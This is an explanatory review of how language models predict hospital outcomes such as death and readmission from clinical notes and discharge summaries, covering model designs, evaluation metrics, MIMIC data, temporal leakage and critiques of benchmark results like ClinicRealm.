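# Safety and reliability of predictions that language models make from clinical notes and discharge summaries

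## How a language model turns clinical notes into a prediction

A hospital's electronic health record consists of structured data, which are codes and numbers such as laboratory values, diagnoses and prescriptions, and clinical notes, which are the free text that staff write during care. The statistical tools that estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital, or of returning soon after leaving, have mostly used structured data because software could do little with free text. Large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can process the notes too. Researchers and some hospitals now use them to estimate from the notes what will happen to a patient.

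A language model can work straight from clinical notes, which avoids much of the work of extracting and cleaning structured inputs. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a readmission model they built at NYU Langone Health in New York. They argue that the work of preparing structured inputs is part of the reason most medical prediction algorithms are published but never used on a ward. However, a model that reads the notes directly also takes in whatever is out of date, ambiguous or wrong in them, and can add errors of its own.

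### What the notes hold

An emergency patient usually gets a triage note within minutes of arrival. The admitting doctor then writes a "history and physical", which covers the complaint, past illnesses, examination and first plan. Progress notes follow, typically one a day from the doctors and more from the nurses, along with entries by physiotherapists and social workers. A doctor writes the discharge summary, which recounts the stay and the follow-up plan, around or after the time the patient leaves. A prediction made on the first day can use only that day's notes. A test that includes later text has temporal leakage, which is the use of information that would not have existed when the prediction was due.

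A diagnosis code can record that a woman has heart failure. The notes may add that she lives alone up two flights of stairs, that she needed two people to help her stand on Tuesday, and that the doctor is not convinced pneumonia explains her fever. Home circumstances, frailty and doubt about the diagnosis are all relevant to whether she will return to hospital within the month, but coded fields capture them poorly. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tried to predict which patients sent home from emergency departments in New York and Nashville would return within nine days and need admission. They wanted the notes for the course of the symptoms, the response to treatment and the clinician's overall impression. In psychiatry, a prescription table may show only that a patient stopped a medicine. Yoon, Ren and colleagues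 (2025), in *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*, point out that stopping means different things depending on whether the reason was side effects, lack of benefit or something else.

### Why clinical language is easy to misread

In an invented example, a clinical note reads "78F w/ CHF, ?PNA, no e/o DVT. FHx: mother MI 62. Breast ca 2009. Lives alone, dtr away til Fri." This means that a 78-year-old woman has congestive heart failure and possibly pneumonia, with no evidence of a clot in her leg veins. Her mother had a heart attack at 62, and the patient had breast cancer in 2009. She lives alone, and her daughter is away until Friday. A program that only matched terms would wrongly record a clot, a heart attack, current cancer and definite pneumonia. Many abbreviations also have several meanings. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis,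 mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

Modern LLMs handle such sentences far better than term matching does, but they can still make mistakes, and so can anyone who processes or checks the text. When Liu and colleagues wrote rules to detect invented facts in a model's summaries, they had to exclude negated or hypothetical findings, family history and refused procedures to avoid false alarms. Routine cleaning can also destroy meaning before any model receives the text. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of prediction models, replaced every character except letters and digits with a space. This turns "?PNA" into "pna", which removes the doctor's doubt, and a potassium of 3.5 into "3 5".

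Clinical notes also contain a lot of copied text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Doctors, nurses and therapists all duplicated text, and about half of it came from other people's notes. A neurology commentary, *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* (2022), cites a smaller study of some 26,000 physician notes in which doctors had entered only 18% of the text themselves and had copied or imported nearly all the rest. Much of this repetition is harmless. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (2017) singles out the dangerous kind, which is copying information that changes, such as symptoms and examination findings. If "requires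 oxygen" is copied forward for three days after the nurse took the mask off, the model's input contains four mentions of oxygen and no clear sign that three are out of date.

### The fine-tuned encoder

Researchers have built three main kinds of system that make predictions from clinical notes. The oldest uses a fine-tuned encoder, a smaller BERT-type language model that outputs a class or a probability rather than text.

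Jiang and colleagues trained their model, NYUTron, in two rounds. They first hid 15% of the tokens (the words or word fragments into which a model splits text) in 7.25 million notes and trained the network to predict the hidden tokens. This round used no patient outcomes; the network learned which words tend to appear together in clinical writing. They then replaced the component that made those predictions with an untrained classifier and trained the whole network on discharge notes, each labeled by whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days.

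In a classifier of this kind, learned weights turn the network's numerical representation of the note into one score for "no return", z₀, and one for "return", z₁. The softmax function converts the pair into a probability:

p(return) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

During training, the model's loss on each note is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Minimising this loss over the roughly 390,000 labelled notes that Jiang and colleagues used moves p towards the rate at which similar patients were readmitted. The probability is therefore based on observed outcomes, but it can stop matching them when the patients or the writing habits change.

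Some errors arise before the model makes a prediction. Jiang and colleagues cut every note off at 512 tokens, or about 400 words, while the discharge notes in their readmission data averaged about 960 words, so more than half of an average note never reached the model. Accuracy dropped further when they shortened long notes to 300, 200 or 100 words, so the missing text probably mattered. The labels also contain errors, because a patient who is readmitted to a different hospital system usually counts as not readmitted. An encoder also outputs a score without reasons, so a doctor has little to check when the score looks odd.

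### The prompted model

The second design prompts a general-purpose LLM directly. The user writes a prompt containing the notes and an instruction, such as to judge whether the patient will die during this hospital stay, and the model generates a reply. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt includes no solved cases, and few-shot prompting or in-context learning if it includes a few. Neither method changes the model's weights, and a hospital needs few or no labelled records.

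Getting a numerical risk from a generative model is difficult because the model has no output reserved for risk. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and someone has to decide how to derive a patient's chance of dying from those probabilities.

The simplest way to get a prediction from a language model is to ask for a percentage. The model generates the percentage as it does any other text, and a few values make up most of the answers. Patients given the same value cannot be ranked by risk. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave two openly available models coded intensive-care measurements, without notes, from 3,228 patients and asked for the probability of death in hospital. Seven values made up 75% of one model's answers and 87% of the other's.

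Users can get a finer-grained number than a stated percentage by asking the model for "yes" or "no" and taking the probabilities it assigned to those two tokens. Software reports these as logarithms, called "log-probabilities". If "yes" has a log-probability of −2.3 and "no" has one of −0.105, the probabilities are about 0.10 and 0.90. For one of the models that Jang and colleagues tested, this method produced 1,375 distinct values, compared with 55 for stated percentages.

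A fine-grained probability can still be wrong, however. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked two models whether hospital patients had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337 and were no better than chance at distinguishing patients who had a condition from those who didn't. The percentages the models stated were hardly better. Those models are well behind today's, and the inputs were coded values turned into sentences, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model does with notes. The objection in the paper's subtitle, that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", is less likely to go out of date. The probability of the word "yes" measures how likely that word is to come next in the text, and nothing in ordinary language training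 ties it to how often similar patients have the condition.

Letting the model reason before it answers often helps on other tasks, but it can make the token probability nearly useless for telling patients apart. When Jang and colleagues did this, one model's confidence in its own answer never fell below 0.9998 for any patient. This happened because about 72% of that model's rationales ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, which made the final answer almost certain. Running the same question many times and counting the share of "yes" answers restores some gradation, but it took around 30 runs per patient to beat asking the model once for a percentage. Jang and colleagues got much better-calibrated scores by training a model to set out the case for each outcome and then answer with no verdict in between. That training needs labelled outcomes, so it loses the main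 advantage of prompting, which is working without them.

Other errors arise in the text the model generates. The model may treat a negated finding as present, or state something the record does not support (a hallucination), and then reason from that error. Sometimes the model gives no usable answer. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often ignored the required format and that some replies were so long that they were cut off.

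### The two-stage pipeline

In a two-stage pipeline, one model call summarises the notes or extracts facts from them, and a second step predicts from the result. In Liu and colleagues' system, an LLM first summarises how ill the patient is, using the emergency notes and the coded data. An LLM then receives the summary and the coded data, but not the original notes, and answers "yes" or "no". The probability is calculated from the log-probabilities of those two tokens. Some versions of the second prompt also included up to three similar past patients who had returned and three who had not. These examples may improve the ranking of patients, but half of them are patients who returned, compared with about one in eighty in the population.

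The second step doesn't have to be an LLM. Psychiatric discharge notes are around 10,000 tokens long, which is too long for most encoders, so Yoon and colleagues used an LLM to summarize them and fine-tuned an encoder on the summaries. In *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*, Datta, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a conventional classifier an LLM's prediction, the LLM's written reasoning, and coded data. In both cases, the final probability comes from a model trained on real outcomes, which avoids the problem with next-word probabilities.

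However, the second step cannot use anything the summary leaves out. Yoon and colleagues measured this loss indirectly by producing three summaries of every note (a plain one, one on risk factors and a timeline) and training encoders on each kind. Rankings of the same patients differed more between encoders trained on different kinds of summary than between encoders trained on the same kind from different random starting points. Each kind had evidently kept information that another had dropped. A condition that the first step makes up also reaches the second step looking like any other fact, and Liu and colleagues' automated check found unsupported facts in more than a fifth of summaries. One advantage of the design is that a clinician can read the summary and compare it with the chart.

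### What the predictions are for

The table gives the usual targets and the choices that each could influence.

| Target | When the prediction is due | Decision it could sway |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | At discharge | A follow-up call, an early clinic visit, a later discharge |
| Death in hospital | Admission or the first day | Closer monitoring, intensive care, a talk about the aims of treatment |
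| Discharge the next day | Every day of the stay | Beds, transport, medicines to take home |
| Length of stay | At admission | Staffing, and when to start planning the discharge |
| Need for nursing care afterwards | Early in the stay | Referral to a nursing facility or home-care service |

The name of an outcome, such as "readmission", doesn't show exactly what a model predicts. Zhu and colleagues counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. Jiang and colleagues counted any new admission, but left out discharges from rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care. For length of stay, the NYU model predicted one of four bands, from "up to two days" to "more than five". These bands are useful for managing beds but too coarse for telling a family which day to come.

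A missed risk and a false alarm harm different people. If a model overlooks a patient who is about to deteriorate at home, that patient loses the phone call or extra night in hospital that might have helped. A false alarm gives a nurse's time or a bed to someone who would have been fine, and takes it from someone who needed it more. Liu and colleagues suggest that each hospital set its own bands of low, medium and high risk according to these harms. Which error is worse also depends on what the model predicts. When it predicts whether a patient will be ready to go home tomorrow, a false "yes" is more dangerous because it could hurry out someone who is still ill, while a false "no" mostly wastes a bed. A mistaken prediction of death does more harm than wasting resources if it influences a conversation about stopping treatment.

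### Three measures and one example

Suppose 10,000 patients go home from an emergency department and 1.25% of them, or 125 people, return and are admitted. Liu and colleagues found this rate in their New York sample; the other numbers are hypothetical. A model flags 70% of the returning patients as high risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 70% of the others (its specificity).

| | Return and admission | No return | Total |
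|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 2,960 | about 3,050 |
| Not flagged | 37 | 6,915 | about 6,950 |
| Total | 125 | 9,875 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. Here it is 88 out of about 3,050, or roughly 3%. A nurse who phones every flagged patient will make about 35 calls for each patient who will return to hospital. That may be acceptable for a phone call, but it would not justify keeping all 3,050 patients in hospital overnight.

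This is mostly because the outcome is rare. At the same sensitivity and specificity, about 23% of flags would be correct if the 30-day return rate were 11.17%, as it was at NYU Langone in early 2022. A positive predictive value from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the value at another unless their return rates match.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a random patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 125 patients who return and the 9,875 who do not form about 1.2 million pairs, and AUROC is the share of those pairs that the model ranks correctly. The plain flag in the example has an AUROC of 0.70, which sounds respectable, but its positive predictive value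 on the same patients is 3%.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 400 patients a 5% risk of returning, about 20 of them should return. AUROC does not measure calibration. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) defines it as the ability to rank patients "regardless of model calibration". If a well-calibrated model's probabilities are all below 10%, multiplying each by ten does not change the ranking of patients, so AUROC stays the same. But in a group where 125 patients will return, the model would now predict 1,250 returns.

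*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain and found that the best cut-off for calling a patient likely to die was between 0.74 and 0.88 on the prompted LLMs' scale. A doctor who took 0.5 to mean "more likely than not" would have flagged far too many patients as likely to die.

### MIMIC and the limits of one hospital

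Much of the research uses MIMIC, a set of public record collections from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records are de-identified, meaning that details that could identify a patient have been removed or replaced. MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, and the newer MIMIC-IV uses records from 2008 to 2019. Few other sources let outside researchers work with real notes at this scale, and sharing the data lets research groups check each other's results.

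Many findings reflect a single institution's templates, abbreviations, patients (often ill enough for intensive care) and discharge practices. Even the 30-day readmission rate depends on how researchers prepare the data. It is 4% in the version of MIMIC-III that Datta and colleagues used and 6% in the version that Jiang and colleagues used. Across the four hospitals that supplied Yoon and colleagues' psychiatric notes, it ranges from 22% to 34%. Model performance also varies by dataset. NYUTron predicted readmission with an AUROC of about 0.80 on NYU notes and 0.67 after fine-tuning on MIMIC-III.

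Several clinical encoders were pretrained on notes from the widely used MIMIC-III dataset, and Zhu and colleagues could not determine which patients those notes belonged to. Some of the "new" patients in a MIMIC test may therefore be patients whose notes were used to train the model.

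## Accuracy tests on archived records

Most of the evidence on these predictions comes from archived records. Researchers give a model the notes from hospital stays that ended years ago and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. The tests don't affect anyone's care, and one team can run dozens of models on the same cases. These tests measure how well a model predicts past patients' outcomes, but they can't measure whether doctors would have given better care if they had seen the predictions.

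ClinicRealm, a benchmark Zhu and colleagues published in April 2026, compares 15 generative LLMs, 5 BERT-style encoders and 11 conventional methods that use coded data. The LLMs range from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The notes come from MIMIC, and some of the coded data come from COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China. The team set aside 200 patients from each dataset and tested every model on them.

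### Death in hospital, predicted on the first day

Zhu and colleagues combined the doctors' and nurses' notes from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-III stays and had models predict whether the patient would die before discharge. A hospital could make the same prediction 24 hours into a real stay. DeepSeek-R1, prompted without examples, had an AUROC of 0.908, and GPT-5 had 0.898. The best encoder, GatorTron, reached 0.880, even though its developers had pretrained it on MIMIC-III notes and the team had fine-tuned it on 8,750 labelled stays.

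Zhu and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1's lead a significant improvement, but the test is too small to support that. Only 20 of the 200 patients died. Pairing each of them with each of the 180 survivors gives 3,600 pairs, and a lead of 0.028 is about 100 pairs. Each patient who died appears in 180 pairs, so ranking just one of them differently could produce the whole lead. It is safer to conclude that a general model with no training on the hospital's outcomes did about as well as a specialised model trained extensively on them, which is still notable.

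The comparison also limited the encoders to 512 tokens of text, while the prompted LLMs received up to 8,192. Even Clinical-Longformer, an encoder that accepts 4,096 tokens, was limited to 512. An encoder that gets only the opening of the first note may miss a nurse's later entry about falling blood pressure. Some of the LLMs' advantage on notes may therefore come from the longer input, and the encoders could probably have done better with more text.

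### Death, classified from the finished summary

ClinicRealm's highest AUROC from free text is 0.979, which DeepSeek-V3.1 achieved for in-hospital death on MIMIC-IV. The model was given the discharge summary, whose writer already knew whether the patient had died. Zhu and colleagues say that this setting contains temporal leakage and tests document classification, as a stand-in for automated coding, rather than prediction. They deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the notes, but summaries for patients who died differ in many other ways from summaries for patients who went home.

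Other information from after the event gives much the same result. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes after discharge, and the codes include "brain death". Ramadan (2025) reports that these codes alone predict death in hospital on MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. The same caution applies to *Mortality prediction for ICU patients with mental disorders using large language models*, in which Nazih, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on discharge summaries and radiology reports from 11,914 MIMIC-IV patients. The 0.908, rather than the 0.979, is the figure to use for how well LLMs forecast death.

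### Readmission, predicted from the discharge summary

A discharge summary can fairly be used to predict readmission if the doctor has finished it by the time the patient leaves. o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.863 for GPT-5 and 0.760 for GatorTron.

The test set contained 53 patients with the outcome and 147 without. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the uncertainty of an AUROC from these counts. If A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ the number without, the standard error (SE) is given by:

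SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random readmitted patients both score higher than one random patient who was not readmitted. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one random readmitted patient scores higher than two random patients who were not. With A = 0.876, Q₁ is 0.779, Q₂ is 0.818 and A² is 0.767. The three terms in the brackets come to about 0.11, 0.62 and 7.4. Dividing their sum by 53 × 147 = 7,791 gives 0.00104, and the square root of that, 0.032, is the standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.876, from about 0.81 to 0.94.

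Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same standard error, 0.033, by redrawing the test patients at random 100 times. The error shrinks mainly as the number of readmitted patients grows. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.02 either way would take about ten times as many patients. The lead over GatorTron is probably real, since it is about twice the combined standard error. But the confidence interval also contains 0.825, the score of a conventional neural network trained on the coded data alone. The 0.876 score is also the best of many results on the same 200 patients, so it is probably a little too high by chance.

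It is also unclear what the models had to predict. The methods section counts any new admission or death within 30 days, but a note to the data table describes the outcome as a return to intensive care. The May 2025 version of the benchmark prompted models for the probability of "unplanned hospital readmission OR death". A patient who returns for scheduled chemotherapy counts as readmitted under the methods, but a model that followed the prompt would give that patient a low score.

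A bigger problem is that the 53 patients counted as readmitted may include some who died in hospital. Of the 200 test patients, 17 died in hospital. The groups with and without readmission (53 and 147) also add up to 200, so those 17 must have a readmission label even though they never went home. Hospital records give a discharge time to patients who die on the ward, so a rule that counts deaths within 30 days of discharge could easily include them. If it did, they make up almost a third of the 53 "readmissions", and the summaries of their last days would make them easy to identify. If o3-mini-high scored all 17 above every patient without the outcome, its AUROC for the other 36 would be about 0.82.

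This is an inference from the counts, but it would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 predicted death so much better than readmission from the same discharge summaries. In the May 2025 version, Zhu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.976 for death and 0.582 for readmission. A model that gave the 17 dead patients almost no chance of returning would rank them last. If it ranked the other 36 with an AUROC of 0.86, its overall score would be 0.86 × 36/53, which is 0.58. Rerunning the test without the 17 would show whether the inference is correct.

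Developers may also have trained their LLMs on the test records. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility because the makers of commercial models don't disclose their training data. They compared the dates of the models and the datasets, but this can't rule it out, because the MIMIC-IV notes came out in 2023, before any of the leading LLMs in the test. The access rules are more reassuring. Researchers have to apply for MIMIC and accept its terms, so the notes should not be on the open web. A leaked summary would also not normally show whether the patient later came back, although a later summary for the same patient might.

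### Adding coded data to the prompt

GPT-5 did worse at predicting readmission and death when it was given laboratory values and vital signs as well as the summary. Its AUROC for readmission fell from 0.863 with the summary alone to 0.738 with both, and was 0.657 with coded data alone. For death, the AUROC fell from 0.976 with the summary alone to 0.920 with both.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that weaker signals diluted the strong signal in the text, and they warn against assuming that more data is better. A list of values worked best before the note, but when the note came first, performance fell unless the values were written in sentences. Systems trained to merge the two kinds of data avoided the large drop but gained little. The best of them scored 0.822 for readmission, about the same as the neural network that used coded data alone. A hospital that adds laboratory results to a prompt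 that already works should therefore repeat its tests in full.

On coded data alone, conventional methods were still more accurate than LLMs when trained on enough data. AdaCare, a neural network designed for coded records, had an AUROC of 0.943 for predicting death after training on the full MIMIC-IV set. GPT-4o, with a worked example in its prompt, had 0.860. GPT-4o scored higher only when AdaCare was trained on just ten patients, which lowered AdaCare's AUROC to 0.800.

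Zhu and colleagues see this as promising for new diseases, when few records exist. However, their own data from the early COVID-19 outbreak give the idea little support. On those data, a conventional method called CatBoost scored 0.994 after training on ten patients, higher than the 0.968 that Zhu and colleagues had reported for GPT-4o. All these figures for predicting death use coded data from the whole stay, so they also involve some hindsight.

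### The clinician review

Five clinicians reviewed the written reasoning of the best LLM for each task. The pool had 100 cases, 25 for each combination of outcome (death or readmission) and input (discharge summaries or coded data). The reasoning for predicting readmission from discharge summaries was the least trustworthy, despite the task's high AUROC of 0.876. It scored 2.80 out of 5 for accuracy and safety and 3.13 for clarity and usefulness, compared with 4.30 and 4.65 for predicting death from discharge summaries.

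One weakness of the review is that the clinicians saw the true outcome next to the model's answer, and people who know that a prediction was wrong tend to look harder for mistakes. The number of ratings is also puzzling. Five clinicians who each reviewed 20 cases would produce 100 ratings, or one per case on average, but Zhu and colleagues report how closely reviewers agreed, which requires at least two ratings of the same case.

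The table shows how the 100 predictions turned out and how often a reviewer marked an error in the reasoning.

| Prediction | Cases | Factual inconsistency | Omission | Flawed logic | Unwarranted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct all-clear | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarm | 60 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Missed case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The review labels a hallucination, such as an illness the patient never had, a "factual inconsistency." Zhu and colleagues write that these errors are the main cause of false alarms, but they appeared in 17 of the 60 false alarms (28.3%). At least 33 had no marked error of any kind, and the number is higher if any case had two kinds of error. A doctor who checked the explanations against the charts would therefore have found nothing wrong with most of the false alarms. The claim that, in missed cases, models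 identify the right risk factors but underestimate their combined weight is based on one patient.

The number of false alarms may matter more than the errors in them. Sixteen of the 100 patients had the outcome, about what a random draw from the test sets should produce, yet the models flagged 75. They flagged 15 of the 16 patients who had the outcome, but also 60 of the 84 who did not, so the positive predictive value was 20%. These models ranked patients well in the main tests, so their scores probably run too high for the cut-off in use. The study of brain bleeds in the previous section found the same problem, with a best cut-off of at least 0.74. A hospital that used the raw scores without adjustment would label most of its patients high-risk.

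### Fairness

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the models treated patients differently by age, gender and race. Their measures included disparate impact, which compares how often a model flags patients in each group, and equal opportunity, which compares the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags in each group. Zero-shot LLMs generally came closer to equal treatment than many of the conventional models. Some conventional models amplified imbalances in the training data, especially for age and gender, and fine-tuning a language model occasionally made disparities worse. Better prompts and worked examples often reduced disparities.

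A model never trained on a hospital's outcomes plausibly would not learn that hospital's particular biases, but the evidence for this is thin. If the 17 deaths in the MIMIC-IV test set were nine men and eight women, flagging one more of those women would raise the detection rate for women by 12.5 percentage points. A model that flags almost everybody will also look fair on both measures, because it flags nearly all of every group. Given the 75 alarms in 100 cases, some of the LLMs' apparent fairness may come from flagging so many patients.

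### Less favourable results

Before ClinicRealm, the common view was that LLMs predicted outcomes worse than models trained on local data. A leading example, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a conventional method, on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV. Both LLMs are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

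*Predicting 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Using Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) is harder to dismiss, because it used the same kind of document from the same hospital as ClinicRealm and included physicians. Trained machine learning models did better than both the commercial LLMs and the physicians. None of the three reached what the study calls clinical-grade reliability, which it defines as a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) above 0.8. This measure combines all four cells of a table of predictions and outcomes:

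MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct alarms, TN correct all-clears, FP false alarms, and FN missed cases. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

An MCC of 0.8 is a very high bar. In the study's data, 21.1% of patients were readmitted. Suppose a model correctly flagged 90% of them and correctly cleared 90% of the rest, which would be far better than any readmission result described so far. Among 1,000 patients, it would produce 190 correct alarms, 79 false alarms, 21 missed cases and 710 correct all-clears. Its MCC would be 0.74, still below the bar. For death within 30 days, which happened to 3% of patients, the same rates would give an MCC of only 0.41.

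ClinicRealm's best readmission result would also fall short. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.876 means catching about 79% of readmissions while correctly clearing 79% of the other patients, for an MCC of roughly 0.5. The two studies are therefore consistent about how good the predictions are in absolute terms, but they disagree about whether trained models or LLMs perform better. The physicians failed too, which suggests that the task itself is part of the difficulty, since a discharge summary contains little information about, for example, whether a relative will notice swollen ankles in time.

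*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots, through their ordinary web pages, on the records of 300 patients in MIMIC-IV. Each prompt contained the complaint, medical and surgical history, laboratory results and imaging from the patient's first discharge summary. The chatbot rated the risk of readmission as low, medium or high. DeepSeek-R1 was right for 72.6% of patients and OpenAI's o3 for 70.6%. Three older models, LLaMA-3.1, Gemini-1.5 and ChatGPT-4, were right for 33% to 41%.

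These percentages are weak evidence of how well the models predict 30-day readmission, because the correct answer depended on how many times the patient had been admitted over the whole period of the database, with cut-offs at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Half of the 300 patients had been admitted only once, which put them in the "low" group. Answering "low" every time would have been right for 50% of patients, which is better than all three older models but worse than the reasoning models. However, the reasoning models' F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and are averaged here over the three risk levels, were 0.42 and 0.41, almost the same as LLaMA-3.1's 0.41. These similar scores are hard to reconcile with the large jump in the share of correct answers, so the jump needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

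Yoon and colleagues began from the premise that zero-shot LLMs do poorly at complex tasks such as predicting readmission. They used nearly 24,000 psychiatric discharge notes from four hospitals, with about 4,900 set aside for testing, and kept each patient's notes in the same split. Fine-tuning two small LLMs on the full notes gave unstable and often meaningless results. The team did better by training an encoder on three kinds of LLM-written summary at once and combining its predictions, either by averaging the three probabilities or by flagging the patient if any one prediction was positive. The second rule catches more readmissions but also raises more false alarms. This pooled method predicted readmission better than training on a single kind of summary. The result shows that labelled outcomes still help when the summarising model is weak, in this case a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model,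 but not that a current LLM prompted with the whole note would do worse.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What counted as the outcome | Share of patients | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Any admission, or death, within 30 days | 26.5% | AUROC | 0.876 for the best LLM |
| *Predicting 30-Day Mortality and Readmission Using Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Readmission within 30 days | 21.1% | MCC | Nothing above 0.8; trained models best |
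| Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues | Number of admissions in the database, in three bands | 50% "low" | Share correct | 72.6% for the best LLM |
| Yoon and colleagues | Psychiatric readmission within 30 days | 22–34% | Several | Pooled summaries beat single ones |

The headline results can't be compared directly, because an AUROC of 0.876 and an MCC of 0.5 can describe the same predictions. How the outcome is defined matters as much as which measure is used. Counting deaths adds patients whose notes describe obvious decline, while counting admissions over many years raises the score of a model that recognises chronic illness. The share of patients with the outcome also affects both MCC and positive predictive value.

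Much of the disagreement over LLMs is probably due to studies testing different generations of models. In the May 2025 version of ClinicRealm, Zhu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.585 for readmission with OpenBioLLM-8B, which its developers had trained further on medical text, and 0.873 with the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3. Both models received the same summaries and prompt. Researchers who tested only OpenBioLLM-8B would have concluded that LLMs can barely predict readmission.

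### The optimists' case

The strongest argument for prompted LLMs is that they work from instructions alone. GatorTron required thousands of labelled stays, yet it only about matched DeepSeek-R1 on first-day notes and did much worse on readmission. Small hospitals often have neither the labelled data nor the staff to train a model, so a prompted LLM could give them predictions they would otherwise not have.

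The readmission result also holds across models from three companies. In Zhu and colleagues' May 2025 figures, o3-mini-high, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemma-3-4B all had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.88. Gemma-3-4B is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a hospital could use it without sending notes to an outside company. Even if the 17 deaths inflated the best score, the corrected figure of about 0.82 would be slightly above what NYUTron achieved on its own hospital's notes after training on hundreds of thousands of them.

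Another reason for optimism is that the poor results come mostly from older or smaller models. Zhu and colleagues made their last runs in September 2025, so their figures probably understate what newer models can do. Models also shouldn't be expected to be perfect, since physicians given the same summaries missed the MCC target too.

This is good evidence that LLMs can rank patients from notes, and the objections to ClinicRealm don't overturn it. Its weakness is that all three companies' models made predictions for the same 200 patients from one Boston hospital. Their agreement makes a fluke in any one model less likely, but if those 53 readmissions happened to be unusually easy to predict, every model would have scored better.

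## Audits of what the model relied on

A model can score well on archived notes because the text describes how ill the patient is, or because a doctor had already written the answer down. The AUROC may be the same in both cases. An audit tries to distinguish the two cases by checking which parts of the record the predictions depend on and when staff wrote those parts.

Suppose a surgical ward wants to predict at 8 p.m. which patients will go home the next day. Using a nurse's entry from the next morning, which says that a patient has left, is temporal leakage. A surgeon's entry from the afternoon before the prediction, "likely home tomorrow", is available in time, but it states the plan the model should forecast. Staff can also reveal a judgment without writing it down. A doctor who orders blood cultures at 6 p.m. probably suspects an infection, and a model can raise its estimate of the patient's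 risk because of the order alone.

Filtering notes by time removes the nurse's entry but leaves the plan and the order. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) treat leakage as an error that invalidates the test, and the staff's existing judgment as a legitimate input. However, a model that depends on that judgment may be no help before the staff have formed it.

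### Text written too late

As the previous section mentioned, diagnosis codes assigned after discharge predict death in hospital almost perfectly. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, favouring the most cited. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 made the mistake of using that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, which MIMIC's documentation warns against.

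Some of the leaks were not obvious. One of Ramadan and colleagues' models relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which has little to do with dying. They suggest that staff who take the time to record such a minor injury are probably treating a stable patient.

Timestamps can also be misleading, because a note may carry the time of the ward round it describes even though the doctor finished writing it that evening. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by the time the record system stored it and fixing the moment of prediction before choosing any inputs.

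### When a discharge summary comes in time

Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and recommendations for electronic health records data extraction and preparation* that careful handling of timestamps matters less for predictions made at the end of a stay, such as readmission, because nearly everything in the record already exists by then. A finished discharge summary is a fair input if the prediction will be used to decide who gets a phone call in three days or an early clinic appointment.

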